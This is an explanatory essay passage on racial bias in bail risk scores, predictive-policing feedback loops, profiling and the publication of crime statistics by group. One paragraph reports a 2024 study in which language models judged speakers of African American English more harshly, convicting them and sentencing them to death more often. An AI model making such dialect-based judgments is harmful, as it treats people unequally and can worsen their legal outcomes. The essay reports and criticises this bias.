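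Race can also appear to matter within a risk level because the level combines different scores. Medium risk on Hamilton's scale covers scores of 3 and 4. Suppose a score of 3 means a 14% risk and a score of 4 means a 20% risk, whatever a defendant's race. If three-quarters of the Black defendants at this level scored 4, but only a quarter of the white defendants did, their arrest rates would be 18.5% and 15.5%, even though race added nothing once the exact score was known. This could account for part of the Cook County gap. It is a poor explanation for Kentucky, where Black defendants probably also had higher scores within each level but had fewer new arrests.

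Refitting a tool with local data may remove much of the error that a race variable would otherwise correct. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) reports that models built for Broward County tended to predict less well in Kentucky, and vice versa. In Kentucky, two of the paper's simple models were approximately calibrated for Black and white defendants and for men and women. The Public Safety Assessment's score for new criminal activity was not well calibrated at its higher values. These comparisons mostly concern Black and white Americans. Since the results differ even between Chicago and Kentucky, they may not hold for Indigenous people in Canada or foreign nationals in Europe.

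### Why sex and age are different

The federal tool that passed the calibration test for race failed it for sex and age. It overestimated women's chance of a new arrest, the same error that has led some states to adopt separate scores for women. It also overestimated risk for people aged 41 and over and underestimated risk for people aged 25 and under, even though age was already one of its inputs.

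A criminal record can't easily replace age as a predictor, because it takes time to build up. A 45-year-old with five arrests may have collected them over 25 years and stopped offending long ago, while a 20-year-old with five arrests probably got them all recently. In the data on released prisoners, 83% of those aged 18 to 24 with at least five previous arrests were arrested again, compared with 77% of those aged 25 to 29. In the lasso model, people released at 18 to 24 had about 2.7 times the predicted odds of a new arrest for violence (excluding domestic, sexual and fatal violence) as otherwise identical people released at 40 or over.

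For the same violent offences, the model multiplied the odds by about 0.66 if the person was a woman. It dropped sex when predicting drug arrests. Sex can therefore help predict one kind of crime but not another, even in the same group of people.

A court can usually leave race out of a risk score and lose almost no accuracy, so opponents of using race don't have to show that fairness justifies a large increase in crime. Opponents of using age do have to show this, because leaving age out would reduce accuracy much more.

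### How a large gap can add so little accuracy

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's finding that Black defendants score 12% to 19% higher than similar people on COMPAS may seem hard to reconcile with these results. But a group's average can be well above another's while individuals within both groups vary far more. If two groups are the same size and their averages differ by d standard deviations, group membership explains this share of the variation in scores:

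d² / (d² + 4)

In the federal tool, the gap of 0.34 standard deviations means that race explains just under 3% of the variance in scores. Knowing a stranger's race would reduce your typical error in guessing their score by only about 1.4%. The gap could still matter a great deal to the people affected, because a small shift in everyone's score moves many people across a cutoff, and they may go to jail as a result.

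Rudin and colleagues found that race was associated with defendants' COMPAS scores but added little to predictions of those scores. They repeated ProPublica's regression and found that Black defendants had about 1.7 times the odds of a medium or high score, after adjusting for age, sex, previous charges and a few other facts. They then tried to predict what remained of the raw score after subtracting their estimate of the effect of age. For each model that used race, they had another that did nearly as well without it. Adding race reduced the typical error by 2% to 3%, from 0.572 to 0.562 in a linear model and from 0.520 to 0.506 with boosted trees.

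Missing facts can also inflate an adjusted gap, as the missing arrest counts probably did in the 2026 study. COMPAS asks about schooling, work and drug use, but Rudin and colleagues didn't have the answers. If unemployment is more common among Black defendants, its effect on the score will look like an effect of race. The gap would then reflect the jobs that defendants could get, and it wouldn't show that race helps to predict crime.

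Criminal history can be measured in several ways. Skeem and Lowenkamp cite an analysis of 21 studies in which Black and white people differed by only 0.06 standard deviations on one criminal history scale that predicts reoffending well. Sentencing guidelines in four jurisdictions used other measures, which produced gaps of 0.19 to 0.29. If two measures are equally accurate, a developer can therefore reduce the racial gap in scores without using race, by choosing the measure with the smaller gap.

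### Why removing race does not remove the group

Leaving race out of a model doesn't stop its scores from differing by race. In the first example, a court that labels everyone with previous arrests high risk will label half of A and a quarter of B. If the groups are equally large, two-thirds of the people it labels will belong to A, although the court never asked about anyone's group. Zeng and colleagues predicted race from the facts in their data much better than chance, though far from perfectly. They point out that Black prisoners tended to have longer criminal histories.

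Critics disagree about which inputs are objectionable as proxies for race. As Skeem and Lowenkamp describe the debate, the legal scholar Sonja Starr would let courts consider criminal history but not employment, education or marriage, which she regards as proxies for poverty and race. Harcourt objects to criminal history itself and calls it a proxy for race.

Skeem and Lowenkamp reply with a stricter definition of a proxy, under which criminal history would be a proxy for race only if race alone predicted new arrests as well as anything could, and criminal history seemed to predict them merely because it was correlated with race. They found instead that criminal history is a mediator, meaning that it is correlated with race and explains much of the link between race and new arrests. This is a good answer to the claim that a criminal record is just a stand-in for race, but it doesn't address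 the complaint that police created part of the difference in records.

Biased policing can even make group membership look uninformative once a person's record is known, when it does help predict offending. In the earlier example, two people each had two past arrests, but the first had probably committed 4 offences and the second, in a less heavily policed neighbourhood, 10. If both carry on as before, each will have two more arrests. Neighbourhood would then add nothing to a prediction of arrests, although the second person commits two and a half times as many crimes. The tests in this section all use new arrests, charges or convictions as the outcome, so they can't rule out a similar pattern by race.

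Age is also correlated with group membership. In Broward County, the median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicted a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else. The rule used no information about race or past contact with the police, but its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants.

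A model may also use an address as a substitute for a missing race variable. In the earlier example, defendants with previous arrests have a 65% risk in group A and a 55% risk in group B. Suppose 90% of the defendants from one postcode belong to A, 90% of those from another belong to B, and postcode has no effect of its own. A model that includes postcode but not group membership will estimate the risk for defendants with previous arrests at 64% in the first postcode and 56% in the second. It will reproduce eight of the ten points that the developer meant to exclude, and will assign members of B in the first postcode a 64% risk instead of 55%. According to Faddoul and colleagues, the Public Safety Assessment leaves out postcode, income and juvenile convictions because they are highly correlated with race.

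Dialect can signal a person's group membership to systems that read text. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models pairs of texts, one in African American English and the other in standard American English, and asked for judgments about the speaker without stating anyone's race. In hypothetical criminal cases, the models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English and to sentence them to death. In some tests, the paired texts had the same meaning, so the dialect added no information about what the speaker had done.

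Newer models have replaced those that Hofmann and colleagues tested, so a court can't infer from their results how a current model would behave. A court or police force that wants a model to summarise interviews or assess written statements could first run the same kind of test on it. Deleting the defendant's race from the file would not be enough, because the dialect would still be in the transcript.

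## Whether acting on crime rates changes the rates

Policing can change a group's crime rate, which the comparisons so far have treated as something that police and courts only observe. Patrols affect which crimes enter the records and may affect how many crimes people commit. In a feedback loop, predictions direct policing, policing produces records, and those records train the next predictions. Most research on these loops concerns places, but where neighbourhoods are segregated, a distorted rate for a district also distorts the rate for the group that lives there.

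### How the loop works in two districts

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model a police force with one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn of coloured balls represents the crime records, with red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day has three steps:

1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour.
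2. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the district's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, the urn gains a ball of the same colour. It gains nothing for the other district, whatever happened there.

If both districts have the same crime rate, the patrols should split evenly, but in the model the final split depends on the starting balls and on luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, district A is as likely to end up with about 90% of the patrols as with about 50%.

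Now suppose that the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. When the urn is half red and half black, the officer visits both districts equally often, and B supplies 11 of every 21 new balls, or 52.4%. This would also be B's correct share if patrols were proportional to crime. But the extra black balls send the officer to B more often, and once B has 52.4% of the balls it supplies 54.8% of the new ones. In general, if B has a share b of the balls, its share of the new ones is

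11b / (11b + 10(1 − b))

which is larger than b unless b is 0 or 1. B's share therefore keeps growing, and in the long run B gets all the patrols.

With such similar rates, if the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour and follows its average path, B's share of the balls reaches 90% only after the officer has recorded more than 3 trillion crimes. With rates of 10% and 20%, it takes fewer than 9,000. Discarding old records speeds up the process, because each new record then counts for more.

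Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with data from Oakland, California, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The first district started with 609 recorded incidents and the second with 7, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first. Patrols proportional to drug use would have gone to the first district 61% of the time. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model moved towards sending the officer there every time.

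Their correction discards each crime record with a probability equal to its district's share of patrols, so it removes a larger share of the records from heavily patrolled places. Suppose the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and finds 90 crimes in A and 11 in B. On average, the correction discards 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B. That leaves 9 records from A and 9.9 from B, the same ratio as the true crime rates of 10% and 11%. In the urn model, the officer draws a second ball after finding a crime and adds a new one only if the two colours differ. When applied to the data that PredPol used, the correction kept PredPol's simulated predictions close to the right split, though they still fluctuated a lot.

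Residents also report crimes when no officer is nearby, which weakens the loop considerably. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, if reported and discovered crimes count equally, districts with crime rates of 10% and 20% end up with 27% and 73% of patrols, compared with the correct 33% and 67%. With rates of 10% and 11%, the higher-crime district's share settles at 53.6%, slightly above the correct 52.4%. These figures assume that residents of both districts are equally likely to report crimes.

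### Drug records in Oakland

Ensign and colleagues built on a simulation in *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which applied PredPol's published algorithm to Oakland police records of drug crime. To estimate where drug users lived, Lum and Isaac combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas where most residents were non-white and had low incomes had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

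The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, even though the groups' estimated drug use was about equal. Label bias in the police records is enough to produce this disparity without any feedback. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for later predictions. The gap in predicted crime rates between targeted places and other places then kept growing. The size of this effect depends on the 20% figure, which they did not measure.

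One objection is that people may buy or carry drugs far from home. HRDAG, a human rights research group, answers in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. HRDAG adds that the loop doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use. If police find more crime wherever the algorithm sends them, even data that was representative at first will become unrepresentative.

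PredPol says it does not use drug offences or arrests, which is a better defence. The Markup (2021), a news site that investigated the company, also notes that the Oakland study did not examine any actual PredPol predictions. But the company went further and argued that leaving out race data "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations". The Oakland simulation is a counterexample, because its algorithm didn't use race data either.

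### When victims report at different rates

Victims' reports don't depend on what officers choose to look for, but victims report crimes more often in some places than in others. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) studied the consequences in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, using a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. Across the city's 19 urban districts, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims of a crime in the previous six months, and 13% to 33% of victims had told the police.

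The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched these rates, then deleted the unreported crimes. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of the remaining data and had it choose the 50 most dangerous square kilometres on each of 189 days. They repeated the whole simulation 50 times.

The district of Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate and the lowest reporting rate, and the model predicted only 20% as many hot spots there as it actually had. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, the model predicted 126% of the actual number. On average, a square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed at least 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model chose it. A simple moving average of past crimes produced similar errors, so the errors came from the data rather than from one algorithm.

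One remedy is to divide each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate. This brought the number of predicted hot spots in each district closer to the truth, but they were often in the wrong squares because the correction raised the prediction for every square in a district by the same factor. A full correction would require surveying hundreds of small areas separately. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's records with those of similar areas. Auditors can use unusual patterns to decide where to look, but not to estimate how much crime is missing.

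The errors in Bogotá did not follow class lines. Usaquén is one of the city's wealthiest districts, and the areas where the model over-predicted crime included middle-class and working-class ones. Black Americans also do not necessarily report crime less often than others. In a study cited by Akpinar and colleagues, victims reported 44% of assaults where both victim and offender were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations.

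In their simulation, patrols don't affect crime or reporting, so there is no feedback. In a real city they might affect both. If residents report more crime when they see more officers, a loop could develop even without arrest data. Policing can also reduce reporting. In Milwaukee, residents of Black neighbourhoods became much less likely to call the police after news coverage of police violence against an unarmed Black man.

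People can create the same loop without an algorithm. In *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, González, De Martini and colleagues (2025) asked 182 captains in Colombia's national police which of two invented neighbourhoods had more crime. For example, one might have 120 reports and a reporting rate of 75%, which implies 160 crimes, while the other has 100 reports and a rate of 50%, which implies 200. The captains were right 77% of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but only 41% when it had less crime.

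In another version, two cities had equal crime, but one started with a higher reporting rate, and predicting more crime in a city raised its reporting rate in the next round. Thirty-seven percent of the captains fell into a self-reinforcing pattern of over-predicting crime in one city. An algorithm that corrected for reporting rates did not help on average, because the captains who ignored those rates also overruled its advice.

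### Compared with ordinary hot-spot policing

Human analysts also send patrols to places with many recorded crimes, so a fair test of predictive policing compares it with that practice. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's method in Baltimore with two versions of hot-spot policing, one that mapped the density of crime over the past month and one that mapped it over at least a year. Each simulation began on 1 January 2019 and ran for 300 days.

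The simulated officers were more likely to detect a crime if more of them were in the neighbourhood. One officer had a 50% chance, and three had a combined chance of 87.5%. The researchers varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all types or only aggravated assault), and whether the data also included residents' reports. They ran each of the eight combinations 20 times.

PredPol's method detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest average gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in police relative to crime in six settings, and the smallest gap in their average share of officers in five. Over time, however, its results worsened in more settings than those of either hot-spot method, or in as many:

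| What worsened over the 300 days | PredPol | Hot spots, past month | Hot spots, longer period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenness of police across neighbourhoods | 8 of 8 settings | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Racial gap in average share of officers | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

PredPol's gaps also grew fastest on most measures. By the last day, the hot-spot map covering the longer period had become the most accurate method in six of the eight settings. PredPol might therefore do worse over several years, but extending the trends beyond the simulation is risky. Some racial gaps shrank because police attention was shifting from neighbourhoods of one race to those of the other, and if that shift continued, the gaps could grow again in the opposite direction.

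The direction of the bias depended on the type of crime. A neighbourhood was over-policed if its share of police exceeded its share of crime. When PredPol's method used all crimes, most of the neighbourhoods it over-policed were white, such as Mount Vernon and Canton. When the methods used only aggravated assaults, nearly all the neighbourhoods they over-policed most often were Black.

Semsar and colleagues treated Baltimore's recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened. In the settings that included reports, they gave every crime the same 40% chance of being reported. They also assumed that patrols don't deter anyone. The study therefore shows how each method can drift from the recorded pattern, but not whether that pattern was already biased.

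### The Los Angeles field trial

The best evidence from real patrols comes from Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*. Akpinar and colleagues describe the researchers as affiliated with PredPol. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received a daily map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm using reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a human analyst picked them on the other days. The officers did not know whether the algorithm or the analyst had picked the boxes.

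The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between analyst days and algorithm days. In Southwest, the division with the most arrests, Black people made up 66% of those arrested on analyst days and 67% on algorithm days. Total arrests across the divisions were also similar. Inside the boxes, police made about twice as many arrests on algorithm days, but the algorithm had picked places with more crime. The number of arrests per reported crime was about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

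The figures for whole divisions are not very informative, because only about 6% of arrests on algorithm days happened inside the boxes. Within the boxes, the Black share of arrests was 49% on analyst days (82 of 169) and 56% on algorithm days (182 of 326, after adjusting for the number of days). That difference could easily be due to chance, but there were too few arrests to rule out a modest effect.

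The trial can't show whether patrols distort crime records over the long run, because the algorithm and the analysts were used on different days in the same divisions. If patrols on an algorithm day changed what entered the records, the analysts could draw on those records the next day. Any distortion that built up would affect both kinds of day, so comparing them could not reveal it. Each division's trial also lasted less than eight months. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show whether arrests were biased under both methods, and that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or offences that police have discretion over.

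Patrols may also reduce crime itself. At the average amount of patrol time in the Los Angeles trial, crime fell by 7.4% when officers used the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% when they used the analysts', but the difference was not statistically significant. Akpinar and colleagues cite a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no significant reduction in crime, and one in Pittsburgh in which serious violence fell by 34% in temporary hot spots. The Pittsburgh police made only four arrests during 20,000 patrols, so the patrols can hardly have added many arrests to the data.

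If patrols deter crime, reports from the patrolled area fall, and the model sends officers elsewhere. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of loop balancing because it resists change, whereas a reinforcing loop pushes a system further in one direction. A balancing loop keeps patrols in one area from growing without limit, but it may also move police out of a neighbourhood because their presence was deterring crime.

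### When the targeted group responds less

Harcourt also argues that profiling can increase total crime even when the targeted group's higher crime rate is accurate. Profiling may reduce crime in that group, but it leaves fewer officers to watch everyone else, who may then commit more crime. Total crime can rise if the targeted group responds less to policing than others do.

Suppose a city has 10,000 people in group X and 90,000 in group Y. In X, 8% of people are offenders, compared with 4% in Y. Police search 10% of each group, then move 3,000 searches from Y to X. People in X have few legal ways to earn a living, so their offending rate falls only to 6.5%. People in Y notice that police search them less, and their rate rises to 5%.

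| | Group X | Group Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches before | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Offenders before | 800 | 3,600 | 4,400 |
| Offenders caught before | 80 | 360 | 440 |
| Searches after | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Offenders after | 650 | 4,500 | 5,150 |
| Offenders caught after | 260 | 300 | 560 |

The city has 17% more offenders under profiling, but profiling looks like a success because the police catch 27% more offenders. The statistician Cosma Shalizi stresses in a review of Harcourt's book that searches can become much more successful while crime increases. Members of X also rise from 18% to 46% of those caught, although their share of offenders falls from 18% to 13%. If police then treat arrests as a measure of offending, they will move still more searches to X, which connects Harcourt's argument to the feedback loop.

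Profiling can reduce total crime even if the targeted group responds less to searches than the other group. Elasticity here means the percentage fall in a group's offending for each 1% increase in searches. At the start, X's offending rate is twice Y's, so the same percentage fall prevents twice as many crimes per search in X. Moving searches to X therefore increases total crime only if X's elasticity is less than half of Y's. In the example it is far below half, at about 0.06 compared with 0.75 for Y.

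Whether real groups differ that much is unknown. Harcourt states in *Henry Louis Gates and Racial Profiling* (2009) that profiling is counterproductive for reducing crime, but he concedes in *Against Prediction* that data on police searches don't measure how much each group offends or how it responds to policing. Peter Moskos, another reviewer, finds the argument intriguing "but more as theory than as practice". The argument is a good reason to doubt that profiling must reduce crime, but it doesn't establish that profiling usually increases crime.

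Harcourt's argument applies to any group, including men or 20-year-olds. The legal historian Ariela Gross contrasts his view that the problem with racial profiling is the profiling itself with Schauer's view that the problem is the use of race.

*Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2018), a response to Harcourt's book, argues that profiling is always efficient if police implement it properly. In the example, police who wanted to minimise crime would take the groups' responses into account. Each search they moved to X would prevent 0.05 crimes there but allow 0.3 in Y, so they would move searches to Y instead. This defends profiling in general, but only by giving up the rule that police should focus on the group with the higher crime rate. Risse and Zeckhauser's defence of profiling avoids the problem only because it assumes that profiling is the best way to reduce crime.

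### From places to persons

The results of the patrol simulations don't apply directly to scores about individuals. PredPol's predictions change daily as new crimes come in, whereas a bail tool with fixed weights can't create a runaway feedback loop by itself, although the arrest records it uses as inputs may change. A bail score also doesn't send officers to look for new offences by the defendant. If the court releases two people with different scores and police treat them alike, their later arrests can show whether the scores were right.

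Detention creates a different problem, as Ensign and colleagues note, because it hides whether the person would have reoffended. Suppose a tool gives some defendants a 60% risk when the true figure is 30%, and the court detains all of them. The developer cannot discover the mistake from later arrests. If the tool had given them a 10% risk and the court had released them, the developer would soon see from their arrests that the score was too low. A developer who retrains the tool will therefore tend to correct scores that are too low and miss some that are too high, whatever group the defendants belong to.

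Supervision can create a feedback loop. Suppose two people on probation, one with a low risk score and one with a high score, each break a rule four times a year. An officer who sees the first person monthly discovers one violation, while an officer who sees the second weekly discovers three. If the next score counts recorded violations, the gap between their scores will grow even though they behaved identically. Police lists of individuals carry the same risk. Lum and Isaac describe how a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent record, because he was one of about 400 people on the department's "heat list". If officers watch the people on such a list more closely and the list counts their arrests, the extra scrutiny can make the list look accurate.

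## Whether group crime statistics need a stated explanation

Crime figures affect voters and officials as well as patrols and risk scores, and most people who read a published rate know little about how police produced it. People disagree about what a government should do with crime rates for particular groups. Some want it to publish the figures without commentary, because the public paid for them and can judge them unaided. Others want it to add what is known about causes and limits, because readers who see only a figure will assume a cause. Still others think the government should not tabulate crime by group at all, because the figures are unreliable and do more harm than good.

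### Geis's case against counting arrests by race

In 1965 the criminologist Gilbert Geis argued against tabulating American arrests by race, mainly because the figures were inaccurate. He wrote that an arrest count may reflect a police department's efficiency as much as the amount of crime. He thought police might overreport crimes by members of minorities, but he also noted that police were sometimes less inclined to arrest minorities than other people. Newspapers and other users ignored these problems and drew moral lessons from the numbers. Later critics added that the figures strengthen a stereotype of Black and Hispanic people as violent, which encourages racial profiling.

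Some governments follow a policy close to the one Geis wanted. France banned the official collection of racial data in 1978, and Germany, Italy and Japan were also not collecting such data in 2021.

Later research on drug and robbery arrests confirmed Geis's point that the errors can go in both directions. But his argument is much weaker for serious violence, where arrests broadly match what victims report. A ban on all tabulation would discard the reliable figures along with the unreliable ones.

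The usual reply to Geis is that nobody can correct a disparity they can't see. Owusu-Bempah and Millar made this case in 2010 in Canada, where the government seldom publishes justice statistics by race. In the dispute over COMPAS, for example, ProPublica could compare false positive rates only because the data included each defendant's race. If a French court used a tool with the same errors, no outsider could calculate its false positive rates by race from official records. Even California's Proposition 54, a failed 2003 proposal to stop the state from classifying people by race, made an exception for criminal justice data.

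Collecting figures doesn't by itself remove a disparity, however. The United States has collected arrests by race since the 1930s and still has some of the largest racial disparities in criminal justice in the world. France has avoided collecting such figures and still has conflict over race. In 2023, after a police officer shot and killed Nahel Merzouk, a 17-year-old of Moroccan and Algerian descent, protesters accused the police of mistreating minorities, and there were no official racial statistics to check the accusation against.

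Recording a defendant's race and publishing a table of crime rates by race are separate decisions. A court system could keep the information for audits of its risk tools without issuing an annual ranking of groups. But officials would then choose the auditors, and they might exclude outside investigators such as ProPublica.

### What Pennsylvanians think about recording race

Opposition to recording arrests by race has fallen in Pennsylvania, the one American state with comparable polls. Penn State Harrisburg's survey centre asked adults there whether they supported "law enforcement agencies recording arrest statistics by race". In 2010, 59.6% were opposed, compared with 46.3% in 2023. Part of the fall may come from a change in method, since the 2010 poll used landline telephones and the 2023 poll used a web questionnaire.

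Less worry about stereotypes does not explain the fall. On a scale from 1 to 4, respondents' average agreement that recording the figures promotes racial stereotypes was 2.73 in 2010 and 2.77 in 2023. Each additional point on the scale was associated with a 20-percentage-point rise in the probability of opposing the practice in 2010 and a 26-percentage-point rise in 2023. But both surveys asked about support first, so some people may have expressed this worry to justify an answer they had already given.

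People with a high school education or less were more likely to oppose recording than people with graduate degrees, and in 2023 liberals were less likely to oppose it than conservatives. This would make sense if educated and liberal respondents saw the figures mainly as a way to expose discrimination. The question was about recording, so we can't tell from the polls how many supporters would also want the police to publish crime rates by race.

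### Munton's argument that a true statistic can mislead

The philosopher Jessie Munton gives a reason for wanting explanations that applies to any statistic, not only those about race. She argues that a true statistic misleads when people apply it beyond the conditions that produce it. Someone who believes a statistic usually also has some idea, often unexamined, of where else it would hold. That idea can be wrong even when the statistic is accurate, so people need to know why a statistic holds in order to know how far it applies.

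In the hypothetical town introduced at the start, 40 of group A's 10,000 members commit a burglary in a year, a rate of 0.4%, compared with 0.1% in group B. Suppose 30 of the 40 are among the 1,000 members of A who live on an estate where a factory has closed, and the other 10 are among the 9,000 who live elsewhere. The rate in A is then 3% on the estate and 0.11% elsewhere, and the second figure is almost the same as group B's. The 0.4% rate is correct for A as a whole, but it is far too low for members on the estate and nearly four times the actual rate for the rest.

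Police could deal with part of this problem by using a separate rate for each neighbourhood, but they still wouldn't know what to expect when conditions change. If a family moves to another town or the factory reopens, a reader who knows about the factory will expect the rate to fall. A reader who has seen the same accurate figure but assumes that something about members of A makes them burgle houses will wrongly expect it to stay high.

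One reply is that prediction needs only a stable correlation. Sailors relied on tide tables long before anyone could explain the tides, and an insurer can charge young drivers more without a theory of why they crash. If a risk tool predicts well and its developer keeps checking it, a court can use it without knowing why its inputs predict risk.

Officials can use a correlation without knowing its cause if the correlation is stable. Men commit more violence than women in so many places and periods that an official can rely on the direction of the difference, even though researchers dispute its causes. But many correlations that risk tools use are less stable. At the same risk level, Black defendants had higher odds of a new arrest than white defendants in Cook County, Illinois, but lower odds in Kentucky. Arrest rates can also change over time, as when the American drug arrest rate roughly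 halved between 2019 and 2024.

Regular testing is only a partial substitute for an explanation. It reveals a failure only after the tool has given people wrong scores, and if a court detains everyone with a high score, testing may never reveal that some of those scores were wrong. An explanation can help developers anticipate the failure. For example, a developer who knows that a neighbourhood's drug arrests came from a police campaign will know to retrain the model when the campaign ends.

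But Munton's requirement would be impossible to meet if taken strictly. Most of the evidence on why crime rates differ between groups is correlational, and a government that had to settle the causes first could publish almost nothing. A more practical requirement is to tell readers which people, offences, places and years a figure covers, and which conditions are known to change it. In the hypothetical town, a note that three-quarters of A's burglars live on one estate would prevent most of the mistakes, even if nobody could prove that the factory's closure was the cause.

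### How white Americans reacted to racial disparities

Hetey and Eberhardt (2014), in *Racial Disparities in Incarceration*, found in two experiments that white Americans who learned how unequal the prison population is were less willing to change it, contrary to what campaigners often assume.

The first experiment took place at a railway station in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2012. California's "three strikes" law then required a sentence of 25 years to life for any felony after two violent or serious ones, even if it was shoplifting. A real petition proposed to limit life sentences to people whose third crime was also serious or violent. The researchers showed 62 white voters a 40-second video of 80 mug shots, in which either 25% or 45% of the prisoners were Black, and then gave them the chance to sign the petition. Among those who saw fewer Black prisoners, 52% signed, compared with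 27% of those who saw more. Both groups thought the law was too harsh, to about the same degree.

In the second experiment, which was run online, 164 white New Yorkers read about the state's prisons. Some read that 40.3% of prisoners were Black, and the others read that 60.3% were. A third of those who read the lower figure said they would have signed a petition to end the city's stop-and-frisk programme, compared with 12% of those who read the higher one. People who read the higher figure were also more worried about crime, which statistically accounted for part of the difference.

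The railway station result is fragile. The percentages correspond to 15 of 29 people and 9 of 33, and one more signature in the second group would have made the difference statistically non-significant. The New York result is much firmer, but it concerns a hypothetical petition.

Neither experiment tested whether publishing a figure is worse than withholding it, because all participants saw some racial information. People who see no figures may overestimate the disparity. In a pilot study, Hetey and Eberhardt asked 77 people what share of American prisoners are Black. The average guess was 57%, when the true figure was just under 40%. On this evidence, publishing accurate figures could even reduce the reaction the experiments found.

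The experiments are also about who is in prison, which depends on sentencing as well as crime. A table of robbery rates might have a stronger or weaker effect.

Later studies have had mixed results. *Structurally unjust* (2024) lists two that found no effect on policy views and five, including the 2014 experiments, in which information about racial disparities increased support for harsh policies in at least some cases. Brock-Petroshius and Gilens (2025) also review this research in *Race- and Class-Based Messaging and Anti-Carceral Policy Support*, but count two of those five, by Gottlieb and by Peffley and colleagues, among the studies that found no effect. Since reviewers classify the same studies so differently, the safest reading is that disparity figures alone seldom increase white Americans' support for reform, and that how often they reduce it is unsettled.

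### Whether adding an explanation helps

In 2018 Hetey and Eberhardt suggested three ways to present disparities without provoking this reaction: give context, challenge the association between Black people and crime, and draw attention to the institutions involved. The political scientist Franklin Gilliam had already made a similar point in a reply to their experiments. He argued that there is no such thing as an "unframed" fact, because people who get a number without an explanation use the first explanation that comes to mind. He thought most Americans explain racial disparities by assuming that discrimination is largely over and that the remaining gaps come from a lack of hard work.

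Some evidence suggests that the explanation a person already holds matters. *Structurally unjust* reports that people who think of racism more as a matter of laws and institutions than of individual prejudice were more likely to see racial inequality in criminal justice. Among white Americans, these beliefs, together with how much a person favours social hierarchy, predicted support for policies that affect the disparities. But people who already hold such beliefs may differ in many other ways, so these findings can't show what happens when a statistics office supplies the explanation.

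The experiment by Brock-Petroshius and Gilens comes closer to a direct test. In 2023, they asked 2,320 voters in Los Angeles County for their views on three proposals to rely less on police and jails. Later in the survey, each voter read one of four arguments for such policies, or none, and answered the same questions again. The arguments explained the problem in terms of race, class or both, and one version of the combined argument added that powerful people stir up fear to divide the public. Many voters also read an argument on the other side.

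The explanation based on race raised support among Black voters, and the one based on class raised it among Latino voters. A message that combined race and class raised it in both groups. None of the four messages significantly changed the views of white or Asian voters. White voters were the group that had reacted against disparity figures in the earlier experiments, so this result weakens the case that a paragraph of context can prevent that reaction.

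Brock-Petroshius and Gilens describe a more encouraging result from health research. In a 2024 experiment, Christiani and colleagues told white Americans that Black people were just as willing to be vaccinated against Covid-19 but had more trouble getting time off work and reaching clinics. People who read this became more supportive of several policies to reduce racial inequality. The results may differ because many people blame an offender for a crime regardless of the circumstances behind it, while few blame a patient for living far from a clinic.

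All of these experiments measured success by support for a policy, which is a poor test of whether an explanation informs people. A reader could understand a robbery rate and still favour tougher policing, perhaps out of concern for the victims. Another could support reform while wrongly believing that biased arrests explain the whole gap in robbery rates. A better experiment would test for the kind of mistake that concerns Munton. It would give people a crime rate, with or without a note on its limits, and ask what the rate implies about a stranger from the group, or about the same group in another city.

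### How an explanation can mislead

People who favour publishing crime figures without explanation have good reason to distrust official explanations, because the same explanation can be right for one offence and wrong for another. "These figures partly reflect where police patrol" is an important warning beside a table of drug arrests, but it would mislead beside a table of murders, since police rarely discover murders on patrol.

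An explanation can also persuade. Gilliam reports research with the FrameWorks Institute, where he was a senior fellow, in which disparity figures increased support for reform when they followed an appeal to pragmatism, such as the argument that it makes little sense to keep building prisons for non-violent offenders. This may be good advice for a campaign, but a statistics office that followed it would be choosing its wording to win support for a policy, and the next government could just as easily put an appeal to public safety first.

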